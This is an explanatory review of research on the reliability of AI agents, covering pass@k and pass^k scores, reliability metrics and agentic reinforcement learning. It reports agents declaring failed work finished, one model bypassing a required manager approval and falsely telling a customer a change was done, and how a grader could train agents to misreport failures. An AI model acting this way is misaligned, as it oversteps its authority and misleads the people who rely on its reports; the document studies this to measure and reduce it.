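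Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 attempts per model. The table shows ten of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% |
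| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 84.6% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 13.8% |

None of the other eight models passed more than 16 tasks all 20 times.

The last two columns differ because the paper uses the shortcut, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, for its pass^20 scores. A task that an agent passes 19 times out of 20 adds 0.36 of a task to pass^20 under the shortcut, but nothing under the strict count, which uses the formula with combinations. Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because it still separates models on hard tasks, where few of them pass every time. But the published score for Opus 5 matches the strict count exactly, which suggests that the paper used different formulas for different models.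 The last column is therefore the fairer comparison. In that column, Kimi-K3 falls from 57.4% to 13.4%, rather than to 17.6%.

### Where the failures fall

If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass a given task 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Instead, it passed 241 of the 507 tasks all 20 times, failed 106 every time, and had mixed results on the other 160. So Opus 5 is much closer to Agent A than to Agent B, and its failures cluster on particular tasks.

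Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks. Its average is within a point of GPT-6 Astra's, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 68. A buyer who looked only at pass@1 would think the two were interchangeable. On pass@20, Kimi-K3 ranks first among the 18 models and Astra ranks below most of them.

The counts also show that one success is better evidence of reliability for some models than for others. Tasks that the model passed every time account for 78% of Astra's successful attempts, 71% of Opus 5's, 39% of GPT-5.4's and 23% of Kimi-K3's. Someone who sees Kimi-K3 complete one of these tasks in a demonstration should therefore expect it to fail the same task at some point.

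Most of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed are possible. There were only 31 tasks that Kimi-K3 never passed, so it passed at least 75 of the 106 at least once. Perhaps Opus 5 consistently interprets some of the policies in a way that the answer key doesn't accept. A firm could look for such a pattern and correct it with a clearer instruction. Kimi-K3's occasional failures would be harder to trace.

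Results also depend on the kind of business. Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 80.7% on retail tasks and 50.0% on hotel bookings. Opus 4.6 scored 68.6% on retail but 8.3% on car insurance, so a pilot in either of those areas would have been very misleading about the other.

Passing 20 trials out of 20 is good evidence of reliability but not proof, because an agent with a true success rate of 86% would still do so about 5% of the time. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time passes all 20 only 36% of the time, so pass^20 is a harsh measure for work in which an occasional failure is acceptable. A pass^k score is of little use unless the tester chose *k* to suit the job.

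### Failed runs that looked finished

Li and colleagues checked how many of the 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models would have been visible as failures without looking at the database.

| What a simple monitor would see | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent marked the job as done and asked no further question | 85% |
| It had also made at least one call that changes records | 81% |
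| In addition, the last tool response contained no error | 67% |

A monitor that relied on all three signs would have accepted two-thirds of the failures as finished work. In the database, however, 78% of the failed attempts left at least one field with the wrong value, 43% made an unwanted change, and 25% omitted a necessary one. (One attempt can have several of these faults.) The agents in the office test described earlier also reported most of their faulty files as complete.

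In one failed run, an employee of the digital bank asks for an upgrade from read-only to write access on an internal system. The agent finds the policy, which requires a new access request when the current and requested levels differ, but it tries to grant the access directly. The tool returns an error because the employee already has access, and the agent doesn't recover from the error.

Li and colleagues classify about 80% of failures as this kind of tool problem, averaged across 14 models. Tool problems probably caused a smaller share, because the researchers gave each failed run a single label and checked for unresolved tool errors first. A run with both an unresolved tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool error.

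### Some of the inconsistency comes from the test

The simulated user also varies from one attempt to the next, so pass^20 measures how well an agent copes with different wording as well as how consistent it is. The simulated user sometimes invents facts. Two models reviewed 19,390 of its messages and flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, so the true rate may be lower. The models flagged 24% of the messages in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 1.7% of those with Opus 5, so the simulated user may have caused some of GPT-5.2's failures. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures of the agent.

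In other ways the test is too easy. The simulated user is always patient and never changes their mind or misremembers an order number. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) varied the personalities of simulated customers and found that an agent passed the same task 50% or 100% of the time depending on the customer's personality. This is a reason to test with difficult customers, but the experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, too few to estimate how much they matter.

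### Why computer-use agents are inconsistent

Customer-service tasks give the agent the same tools and text each time, but an agent that works from screenshots also has to deal with a changing screen. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks from the original OSWorld to find out why such agents succeed on one run and fail on the next. An agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

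The most obvious possible cause of inconsistent results is the randomness in how a model chooses its words. The researchers removed this randomness from three small open models by making them always pick the most likely next token and preventing other requests on the same computer from affecting the calculation. They also tried giving each agent the same written plan on every run. The table shows pass^3.

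| Model | Normal | Fixed decoding | Fixed decoding and fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Fixed decoding helped two of the models and hurt the third, but it didn't make any of them consistent. With fixed decoding, the Qwen model passed 29.3% of single attempts but only 16.6% of tasks in all three attempts. If nothing else had varied, the two figures would have been equal. The remaining differences between attempts must have come from outside the model, such as a window taking slightly longer to open. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness may even help an agent adapt to such changes.

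They then tested three stronger models, changing the desktop or the instructions. The desktop changes were meant to be cosmetic: a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon set and time zone. These are the pass^3 scores.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes between runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
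| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 scored more than five points lower after the cosmetic changes. GPT-5 dropped about four points, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 barely changed. Sonnet 4.6's larger drop is a little surprising because it was the most consistent of the three models, though it also started with the highest score.

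Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, about three times as much as the cosmetic changes had lowered it. Sonnet 4.6 gained six points, about as much as it had lost from those changes, and Kimi K2.5 gained less than three. One original task was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, which is a reasonable reading, but the grader required a change to the default for all future documents. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent may pick a different one each time.

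However, these gains probably overstate what clearer writing would achieve at work. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions using the grader's own script, so the new versions included details that an ordinary user might not know to mention. The new versions also reproduced some of the grader's mistakes. In one task, the user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty grader accepted only three. The rewritten task asked for three, and the agent went from failing all three attempts to passing all three. The agent had become no more reliable, and a real user would have been missing two addresses.

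Retrying has a similar limitation. The grader in the experiment told the agent whether it had failed, but in an office somebody would have to notice the mistake first, which is difficult when most failed runs look finished. Feedback on what was wrong helped every model more than being told only that the attempt had failed, and for Kimi K2.5 the difference was almost 14 points. Agents that ask about an ambiguous request before they start might get some of this benefit without the failed attempt.

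The researchers also compared an agent's successful and failed runs, wrote a plan based on what had worked, and gave it to the agent for later runs with the clarified instructions. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi K2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. A plan drawn from experience therefore seems more useful than one written in advance, but it doesn't help every model, and this method needs a reliable record of which earlier runs succeeded.

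### Four dimensions of reliability

Succeeding repeatedly at the same task is only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, found four recurring concerns, and proposed twelve metrics to cover them. The table gives one formula for each concern, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Dimension | What it covers | One of its formulas |
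|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives rewording, changed data formats and tool faults | Accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on the originals, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
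| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

If an agent succeeds on four of five runs of a task, *p* is 0.8 and its consistency on that task is 0.36. If it succeeds on all five, its consistency is 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests has a robustness score of 0.75. The predictability formula, known as the Brier score, penalizes confident mistakes most. An agent that is 90% sure and wrong adds an error of 0.81 to the average, while one that is 50% sure adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong.

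The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster, and they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 checked τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They also had GPT-4o write five casual rewordings of each task, changed the format of dates and field names, and made some tool calls fail.

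- **Consistency** was low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- **Robustness** to tool faults and changed formats was close to the maximum for most models. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can send an agent off on the wrong web search.
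- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become better at telling which particular tasks they got wrong. Someone deciding which answers to check needs to know that.
- **Safety** improved in the newest models. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

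Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over about two years, agents' accuracy rose rapidly but their reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly rose on GAIA.

Part of this gap comes from how they define and combine the metrics. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. If it improves from zero successes in five attempts to three, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most people would prefer the improved agent. MiniMax-M2.5, the weakest model on ThinkingBox-Bench, succeeded on 0.2% of attempts and failed every attempt at 504 of the 507 tasks. Its consistency by this formula would be at least 0.99, higher than Opus 5 could score given its results. The formula may also explain why small models did so well on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models were more consistent on harder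 GAIA tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

The consistency score is deliberately separate from accuracy, and there is a good case for this, because an agent that always fails at the same things is easier to plan around than one that fails at random. But a consistent agent may be failing consistently, so the score can't be read on its own. The pass^k measure gives no credit for predictable failure, and a low score could mean either poor ability or poor consistency.

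Averaging also slows the rise in the overall score, because two of the three parts of the robustness score, robustness to faults and to changed formats, were already near their maximum. It also lets a strong dimension make up for a weak one. An agent that scores 0.95 on two dimensions and 0.2 on the third gets 0.7 overall, the same as an agent that scores 0.7 on all three, although few firms would treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the equal weights are a choice and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their own work. For example, a company that wants varied ideas from a brainstorming agent could leave consistency out.

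The safety score has the same problem, even though it is separate from the other scores. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on one task in 100 and an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on four tasks in 100 both score 0.99. If the severe violation is deleting a customer database, the first agent is far more dangerous. Anyone using the score should also see the number of severe violations.

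Rabanser and colleagues respond to a more basic objection, that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. ThinkingBox-Bench supports this with Astra and Kimi-K3, which have almost the same accuracy but fail very differently.

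The results on 15 models also have other limits. Twenty-six tasks is a small number, a language model judged the safety violations, and the researchers ran each benchmark with only one harness. They set the randomness to zero for models that allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

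Their newest models date from spring 2026, and the ThinkingBox-Bench results suggest that consistency has improved since. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, pass@1 roughly doubled, from 32.1% to 66.5%, while the share of tasks passed on all 20 attempts more than tripled, from 13.8% to 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra passed almost three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its average pass rate was slightly lower. Kimi-K3, released the same month as Opus 5, did not show the same improvement.

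## How does limited agentic reinforcement learning show up in results?

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score on ThinkingBox-Bench, but Astra repeats its successes far more reliably. Differences in training may explain part of such a gap. In agentic reinforcement learning, a model practises multi-step tasks and training reinforces the attempts that worked. One of its clearest effects is that the agent succeeds more often at tasks it could already do some of the time, so a model that has had little of this training may look capable but erratic. A small model, a poor search engine or a tight token limit can produce similar results, so a lack of this training is hard to diagnose from scores alone.

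### How the training loop works

A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the text and tool calls from the two successes slightly more likely, and those from the six failures slightly less likely. A cap on the size of each adjustment keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

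If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although the attempts took just as long to run.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training can penalize good steps along with bad ones. If an agent reads 31 receipts correctly and misreads the last, the 31 correct readings also become slightly less likely. Over many attempts this tends to cancel out, because correct readings appear more often in successes than in failures. But a longer task has more steps that could have caused the result, so the model usually needs more attempts to learn which ones mattered.

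Developers vary the formula. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSailor-V2*, trained a web research agent with a version that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That version would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example above. The division matters most when success is rare, because it reinforces those successes more strongly. A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65 with the division and about +0.88 without it.

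The choice of tasks matters at least as much, because the model learns from a group of attempts only if their results are mixed. The table shows how often eight independent attempts produce mixed results.

| Model's success rate on the task | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

At a 1% success rate, the model needs about 100 attempts to produce one useful group. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model sometimes passes. For ThinkingBox's training run, Li and colleagues estimated the untrained model's success rate on each candidate task from a few attempts, allowing for the uncertainty in such a small sample. For their largest run, they dropped tasks that the model probably passed less than 8% or at least 90% of the time, which left 187 tasks for training. When a group still contained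 only successes or only failures, they replaced it with another.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem of empty groups because the model imitates successful trajectories. But those trajectories mostly show what a stronger agent did, and the model being trained will make different mistakes. *SAIL*, a project to train agents for scientific work, uses reinforcement learning as its final stage for this reason. According to *SAIL* (2026), this training puts the model in situations that result from its own actions, including failed tool calls and unsuccessful first tries.

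### Why long web tasks are slow and costly

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and training data, has released unusually detailed figures on the money and time this training takes. According to its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a research agent often makes more than 100 searches in a single attempt, and one training run can produce about 10 million queries. In its comparison, search fees came to $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 with documents stored locally. The average wait for searches was 186 seconds per attempt on the live web and 0.8 seconds locally.

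A large company could easily pay $4,548, but researchers usually need many runs to find settings that work. Delays are harder to reduce by spending more, because search providers limit how many requests a customer can make per second. Once training reaches that limit, adding processors doesn't speed it up. Hard questions make the delays worse. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and makes 100 searches per attempt, it needs more than 10,000 searches to produce one useful group.

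The live web also makes the scores less reliable. A search service might time out during an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, and training would then discourage sensible behaviour. In WebSailor-V2, Li and colleagues limited this problem by storing results for reuse, retrying failed requests and switching to backup services. They also found that learning from every failed attempt could eventually make the model's output format collapse, so they ignored attempts that reached the length limit before giving an answer but penalised those with invalid tool calls.

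These costs have led developers to train agents on shorter attempts. According to Ai2, open research agents before DR Tulu 2 were trained with limits of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some were allowed as few as 10 tool calls per attempt. DR Tulu 2's training allowed up to 128,000 tokens and 150 calls. A model can therefore go through a lot of reinforcement learning with almost no practice at long tasks, so when a developer reports "agentic reinforcement learning", it helps to know how long the attempts were.

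### The same model before and after training

The best evidence of what agentic reinforcement learning does comes from testing the same model before and after the training, with the same tools and limits. Model size, search engine and harness then can't explain any difference in the results.

WebSailor-V2 fine-tunes Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on successful trajectories and then applies reinforcement learning. It tests the model after each stage.

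| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 24.4% | 35.3% | 10.9 points | 7.5 points |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 28.3% | 44.1% | 15.8 points | 12.2 points |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 61.7% | 73.7% | 12.0 points | 3.0 points |
| GAIA, 103 questions | 66.0% | 74.1% | 8.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | 30.6% | 6.7 points | – |

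On xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, the model's chance of getting a question right in one attempt rose much more than its chance of getting it right at least once in three attempts. The model could already answer most of those questions in at least one of three attempts, and training made it answer them correctly more often. On the two BrowseComp tests, both measures rose substantially. Li and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning expanding what the model can do on hard problems.

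That may be right, but the pass@3 results don't establish it. Suppose training raises a model's chance of answering a hard question from 5% to 15%. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts rises from 14% to 39%, even though it could occasionally answer the question before training. To show that a model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, a tester would need many more than three attempts per question.

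Chen and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained DR Tulu 2 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. The agent scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, above WebSailor-V2's 35.3%. Across ten tests of research skills it averaged 49.3, while the best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6. Qwen3.5-397B, almost 100 times the size of DR Tulu 2, averaged less than a point higher.

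The 44.6% is a final score, so it doesn't show how much of the agent's ability came from training. A more useful measure for that is the researchers' separate comparison of accuracy on the live web in general search, finance and science. The untrained model scored 27.5%, a version trained on the live web scored 35.4%, and one trained on stored documents scored 38.2%. Training therefore added roughly 8 to 11 points. These are not BrowseComp scores, so subtracting 27.5 from 44.6 would not give the gain from training.

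The "untrained" Qwen3.5-4B already had whatever post-training Alibaba had given it, so the comparison measures what more reinforcement learning added to a finished model. A model that had never used tools might have gained more or much less.

ThinkingBox's training run provides the best evidence on consistency. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps on tasks outside the benchmark. Each step consisted of 18 scheduled groups of eight attempts followed by an update to the model, for a total of about 7,200 attempts, plus any replacements. The model's average success rate on the 507 benchmark tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

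*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's average score rose by nine points, while the number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts nearly tripled, from 38 to 107. Before training, the model was behind both GPT-5.6 Sol (82) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (102) on this count, and afterwards it was ahead of both.

The ThinkingBox paper lists the untrained model's pass^20 as 10.93%, which would be about 55 tasks rather than 38. The paper's figure is higher because it uses the shortcut formula described earlier, which gives partial credit for near misses. The fair figure to compare with 107 is 38, since both count only perfect records.

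In one hotel task, a traveller wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room on a $1,450 booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model changed the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunding money and telling the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning improves a model, but even they don't show that the model was weak because it lacked reinforcement learning. Better worked examples or clearer instructions might have fixed some of the same failures.

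### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Before-and-after scores can't show whether more fine-tuning would have done as well. The next best evidence comes from experiments that train versions of the same model with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

*MEMENTO* (2026) compares fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and the two combined for an agent that can compact its context, replacing old parts of its history with a shorter version to free up room. The agent trained with both methods scored 23.9 points higher than the one that was only fine-tuned and 8.8 points higher than the one trained only with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning alone by about 15 points.

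The details of the experiment still favor fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning began, the fine-tuned model was no more accurate than the model without fine-tuning, though it compacted its context more than four times as often. The model without fine-tuning almost stopped compacting within its first 20 training steps and never resumed. *MEMENTO* offers a persuasive explanation. The model rarely compacted well enough for the attempt to succeed, so training had few good examples to reward and taught it to avoid the tool. Fine-tuning supplied those examples, and reinforcement learning then made good compaction reliable.

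A model's training is hard to infer from its behaviour. An agent that never uses a helpful tool may have had too little reinforcement learning, or it may have had plenty but begun it before learning how to use the tool.

*ContextPilot* (2026) also measures the two stages separately, in an 8-billion-parameter model that manages its own context. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the model's scores on four long-document tests by an average of 3.62 points. The gain was 5.34 points on BrowseComp+, where the input averages 552,000 tokens. *ContextPilot* suggests that reinforcement learning helps more on harder tasks, and WebSailor-V2's larger pass@3 gains on BrowseComp are consistent with this. The evidence is still thin because the tests differ in much more than difficulty.

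Developers disagree about whether fine-tuning has to come before reinforcement learning. WebSailor-V2 calls it a critical prerequisite, especially for smaller models, because an agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. DR Tulu 2 is smaller still and did well without it. The disagreement probably comes from how capable each model was at the start. Qwen3.5-4B already got 27.5% of DR Tulu 2's questions right, so many of its groups of attempts would have had mixed results. A model that fails nearly everything needs some other way to reach its first successes, most obviously worked examples.

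### Comparisons between different models

The weakest evidence comes from comparing two models and attributing the difference in their scores to training. Such comparisons can be misleading about which model had reinforcement learning. WebSailor-V2 scored 24.4% on BrowseComp after fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, while DeepDive-32B, an agent of similar size trained with reinforcement learning on multi-turn search, scored 14.8%.

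It helps a little when a developer states how much agentic training a release had, as Ai2 did for MolmoWeb, an agent that operates websites from screenshots. The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots* reports that the first version, from March 2026, used supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. It came in 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter sizes and still beat several larger commercial systems on standard tests, so a lack of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a poor ranking.

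The second version appeared in December, and Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, presents it as an advance through reinforcement learning. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an automated French news summary, adds that the agent practised on real websites while another model judged each complete attempt. It gives these scores on Online-Mind2Web, a test of tasks on live websites:

| Model | Online-Mind2Web |
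|---|---|
| MolmoWeb 2, 27B | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% |
| MolmoWeb 2, 4B | 60.3% |

The 27B model's lead over Opus 4.6 is weak evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning, because model size seems to have contributed a lot. The 4B MolmoWeb 2 model scored below Opus 4.6 and 15 points below the 27B model, a gap larger than the 27B model's lead over either competitor. On WebVoyager, another website test, GLM-5.3-Flash scored slightly higher than the 27B model, with 95.4% to 94.2%. Comparing the first and second versions of MolmoWeb doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the largest model grew from 8 billion to 27 billion parameters.

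WebSailor-V2's two checkpoints are a better pair for this purpose. The fine-tuned checkpoint received no agentic reinforcement learning from its developers, and the paper reports its scores alongside those of an otherwise identical model that did. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison with a commercial model, because companies usually release only the finished version.

### Which results suggest too little training?

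Someone who has only the finished model has to infer from its behaviour whether it had too little agentic reinforcement learning. The best-supported sign is inconsistency, meaning a pass@k score far above pass^k. In both WebSailor-V2 and ThinkingBox, training made successes easier to repeat.

Inconsistency has other causes too. The simulated user in ThinkingBox-Bench words its replies differently on each attempt, and web pages change. In the computer-use tests described earlier, clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 points without any further training. A small gap doesn't prove good training either, since a model that fails every time is also consistent.

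The gap between pass@k and pass^k is probably more useful for predicting the effect of further training. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B had mixed results on 415 of the 507 benchmark tasks, which are the tasks GRPO can learn from. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. This suggests that Kimi-K3 would also benefit from this kind of training, but it doesn't show how much its developer, Moonshot AI, had already done.

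**Stopping a search early** is a more ambiguous sign. An agent that was never rewarded for a fortieth search is unlikely to make one. But gpt-oss-20B went from about 2 searches per question to about 24 on BrowseComp-Plus when testers raised its reasoning effort, so a low setting alone can make an agent stop early. The harness can also cut a search short. WebSailor-V2 scored about 16% on BrowseComp with a 32,000-token limit and about 35% with a 128,000-token limit, because its developers counted every question that ran over the limit as wrong. Testers can check for both causes by raising the reasoning effort and the token limit before they blame the training.

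The search tool an agent trains with also matters. Chen and colleagues found, to their surprise, that training with a weaker search tool produced more persistent agents, which were also more accurate on the live web. An agent that always gets good results on its first try has no need to learn persistence. Two models with the same amount of reinforcement learning could therefore give up at very different points.

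Counting tool calls is not much help on its own. On ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.5 calls per attempt and succeeded 58% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged 11.4 and succeeded 6% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that a low count can mean an agent quit early rather than worked efficiently.

**Repeated calls** may be a sign of limited agentic reinforcement learning, but this is supported more by a plausible mechanism than by before-and-after counts. An agent that repeats a failed search twenty times will usually fail the task, so training should discourage the repetition, though this depends on how the developer treats failures. WebSailor-V2's training ignored attempts that reached the length limit without an answer. An agent stuck in a loop is likely to end that way, so it could go through thousands of such attempts without learning to stop. Repetition can also happen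 because the harness has dropped the earlier result from the agent's history, or because the tool returns the same unhelpful error each time. A tester can check for both in the trajectory.

**Declaring unfinished work done** was so common in the office tests and on ThinkingBox-Bench that it is weak evidence about any particular model. Training can reduce it, as the hotel task showed, depending on the reward. If the grader checks only the final records, the agent earns the same reward for correct work whether or not it describes that work accurately. If the grader reads only the closing message, training could teach the agent to make failures sound like successes. An agent may also declare unfinished work done in good faith, because it misread the policy and completed what it took the task to be.

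Limited agentic reinforcement learning shows up as **strong scores on static tests and weak scores on agent tasks**. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B described earlier fits this pattern well. It had the best single-turn score in its comparison but failed every multi-turn conversation under strict scoring. But it was also a small model, and one wrong choice was enough to fail a whole conversation.

Poor retrieval can produce the same pattern in a model that reasons well. GPT-4.1's score on BrowseComp-Plus more than doubled when a better search tool replaced the older keyword method, with no change to the model. A tester who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model had never learned to search.

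Model size is the hardest rival explanation to rule out from the outside, because nobody can enlarge a model without changing anything else. In the ThinkingBox experiments, however, training raised Qwen3.6-27B's average score from 32.9% to 53.2% in only 20 steps without changing its size, so size wasn't what had kept it at 33%. The trained model also scored slightly higher than the newer Qwen3.8-27B did without this training.

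### Narrow gains

Averages can hide how unevenly the training helps. Li and colleagues trained three models on ThinkingBox tasks. They updated every weight in Qwen3.8-27B. For the other two, they used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. These are the average success rates before and after training.

| Kind of task | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
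|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0% → 67.9% | 43.1% → 71.2% | 19.9% → 41.9% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% → 56.5% | 29.0% → 59.9% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| Hotel bookings | 53.4% → 62.7% | 46.4% → 55.5% | 4.7% → 15.4% |
| Bank IT support | 47.9% → 62.4% | 27.8% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 2.4% |
| Consulting support | 45.7% → 54.5% | 18.4% → 43.7% | 2.3% → 3.4% |
| All tasks | 51.7% → 60.8% | 32.9% → 53.2% | 5.7% → 13.3% |

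The smallest model more than doubled its overall score, but most of the gain came from retail. It barely improved on bank or consulting support, where it had almost never succeeded before training. We would expect this from GRPO, which learns from groups of attempts with mixed results, because a model that fails nearly every attempt produces few such groups. A company that needed a consulting support agent would have gained very little from the training, despite the higher overall score.

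Qwen3.6-27B improved by about 31 points on car insurance and 9 on bank support. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, gained most on bank support and least on retail, where it was already doing well. The margins of error for each kind of task are wide (the standard error is typically about four points for the larger models), so small differences between rows mean little, but a difference of more than 20 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

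The trained Qwen3.8-27B averaged 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%, but it was less reliable. Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt, more than twice as many as the smaller model. A buyer who wants an agent to work unsupervised would have good reason to prefer Astra.

### Overfitting to the training environment

An agent can also learn habits that work only in its training environment. If that environment has one refund tool and one company policy, the agent might learn a fixed sequence of tool calls, then fail at a company that requires a different order.

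ThinkingBox kept its training tasks separate from the 507 benchmark tasks and used different models to play the user, GPT-5 Chat in training and GPT-5.4-mini in testing. So the agent didn't improve by memorising answers or by adapting to one simulated user's way of talking. But training and testing used the same sandbox and the same style of grading. With 187 training tasks and about 900 groups, the model also worked on each training task roughly five times on average. The increase from 38 to 107 is good evidence of improvement on similar tasks in a similar environment, but weaker evidence of improvement elsewhere.

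Chen and colleagues trained DR Tulu 2 on several areas in sequence, and its average score kept improving as they added science and finance, including on tests outside the areas it had trained on. Ai2 also reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task. All of these tasks involve searching and reading, so we can't tell from these results whether the gains would carry over to an agent that edits records.

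Training an agent on a benchmark's own questions does not guarantee a high score on it. Li and colleagues, who developed WebSailor-V2, got substantially poorer results when they trained on BrowseComp's questions than when they used their own synthetic ones. They suspect that BrowseComp's questions are too few and too irregular for a model to learn a general pattern from them. They also conclude that the data and a stable training environment probably matter more than the choice of algorithm. Two developers could therefore report the same number of training steps and end up with very different agents.

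### Does simulated search carry over to the live web?

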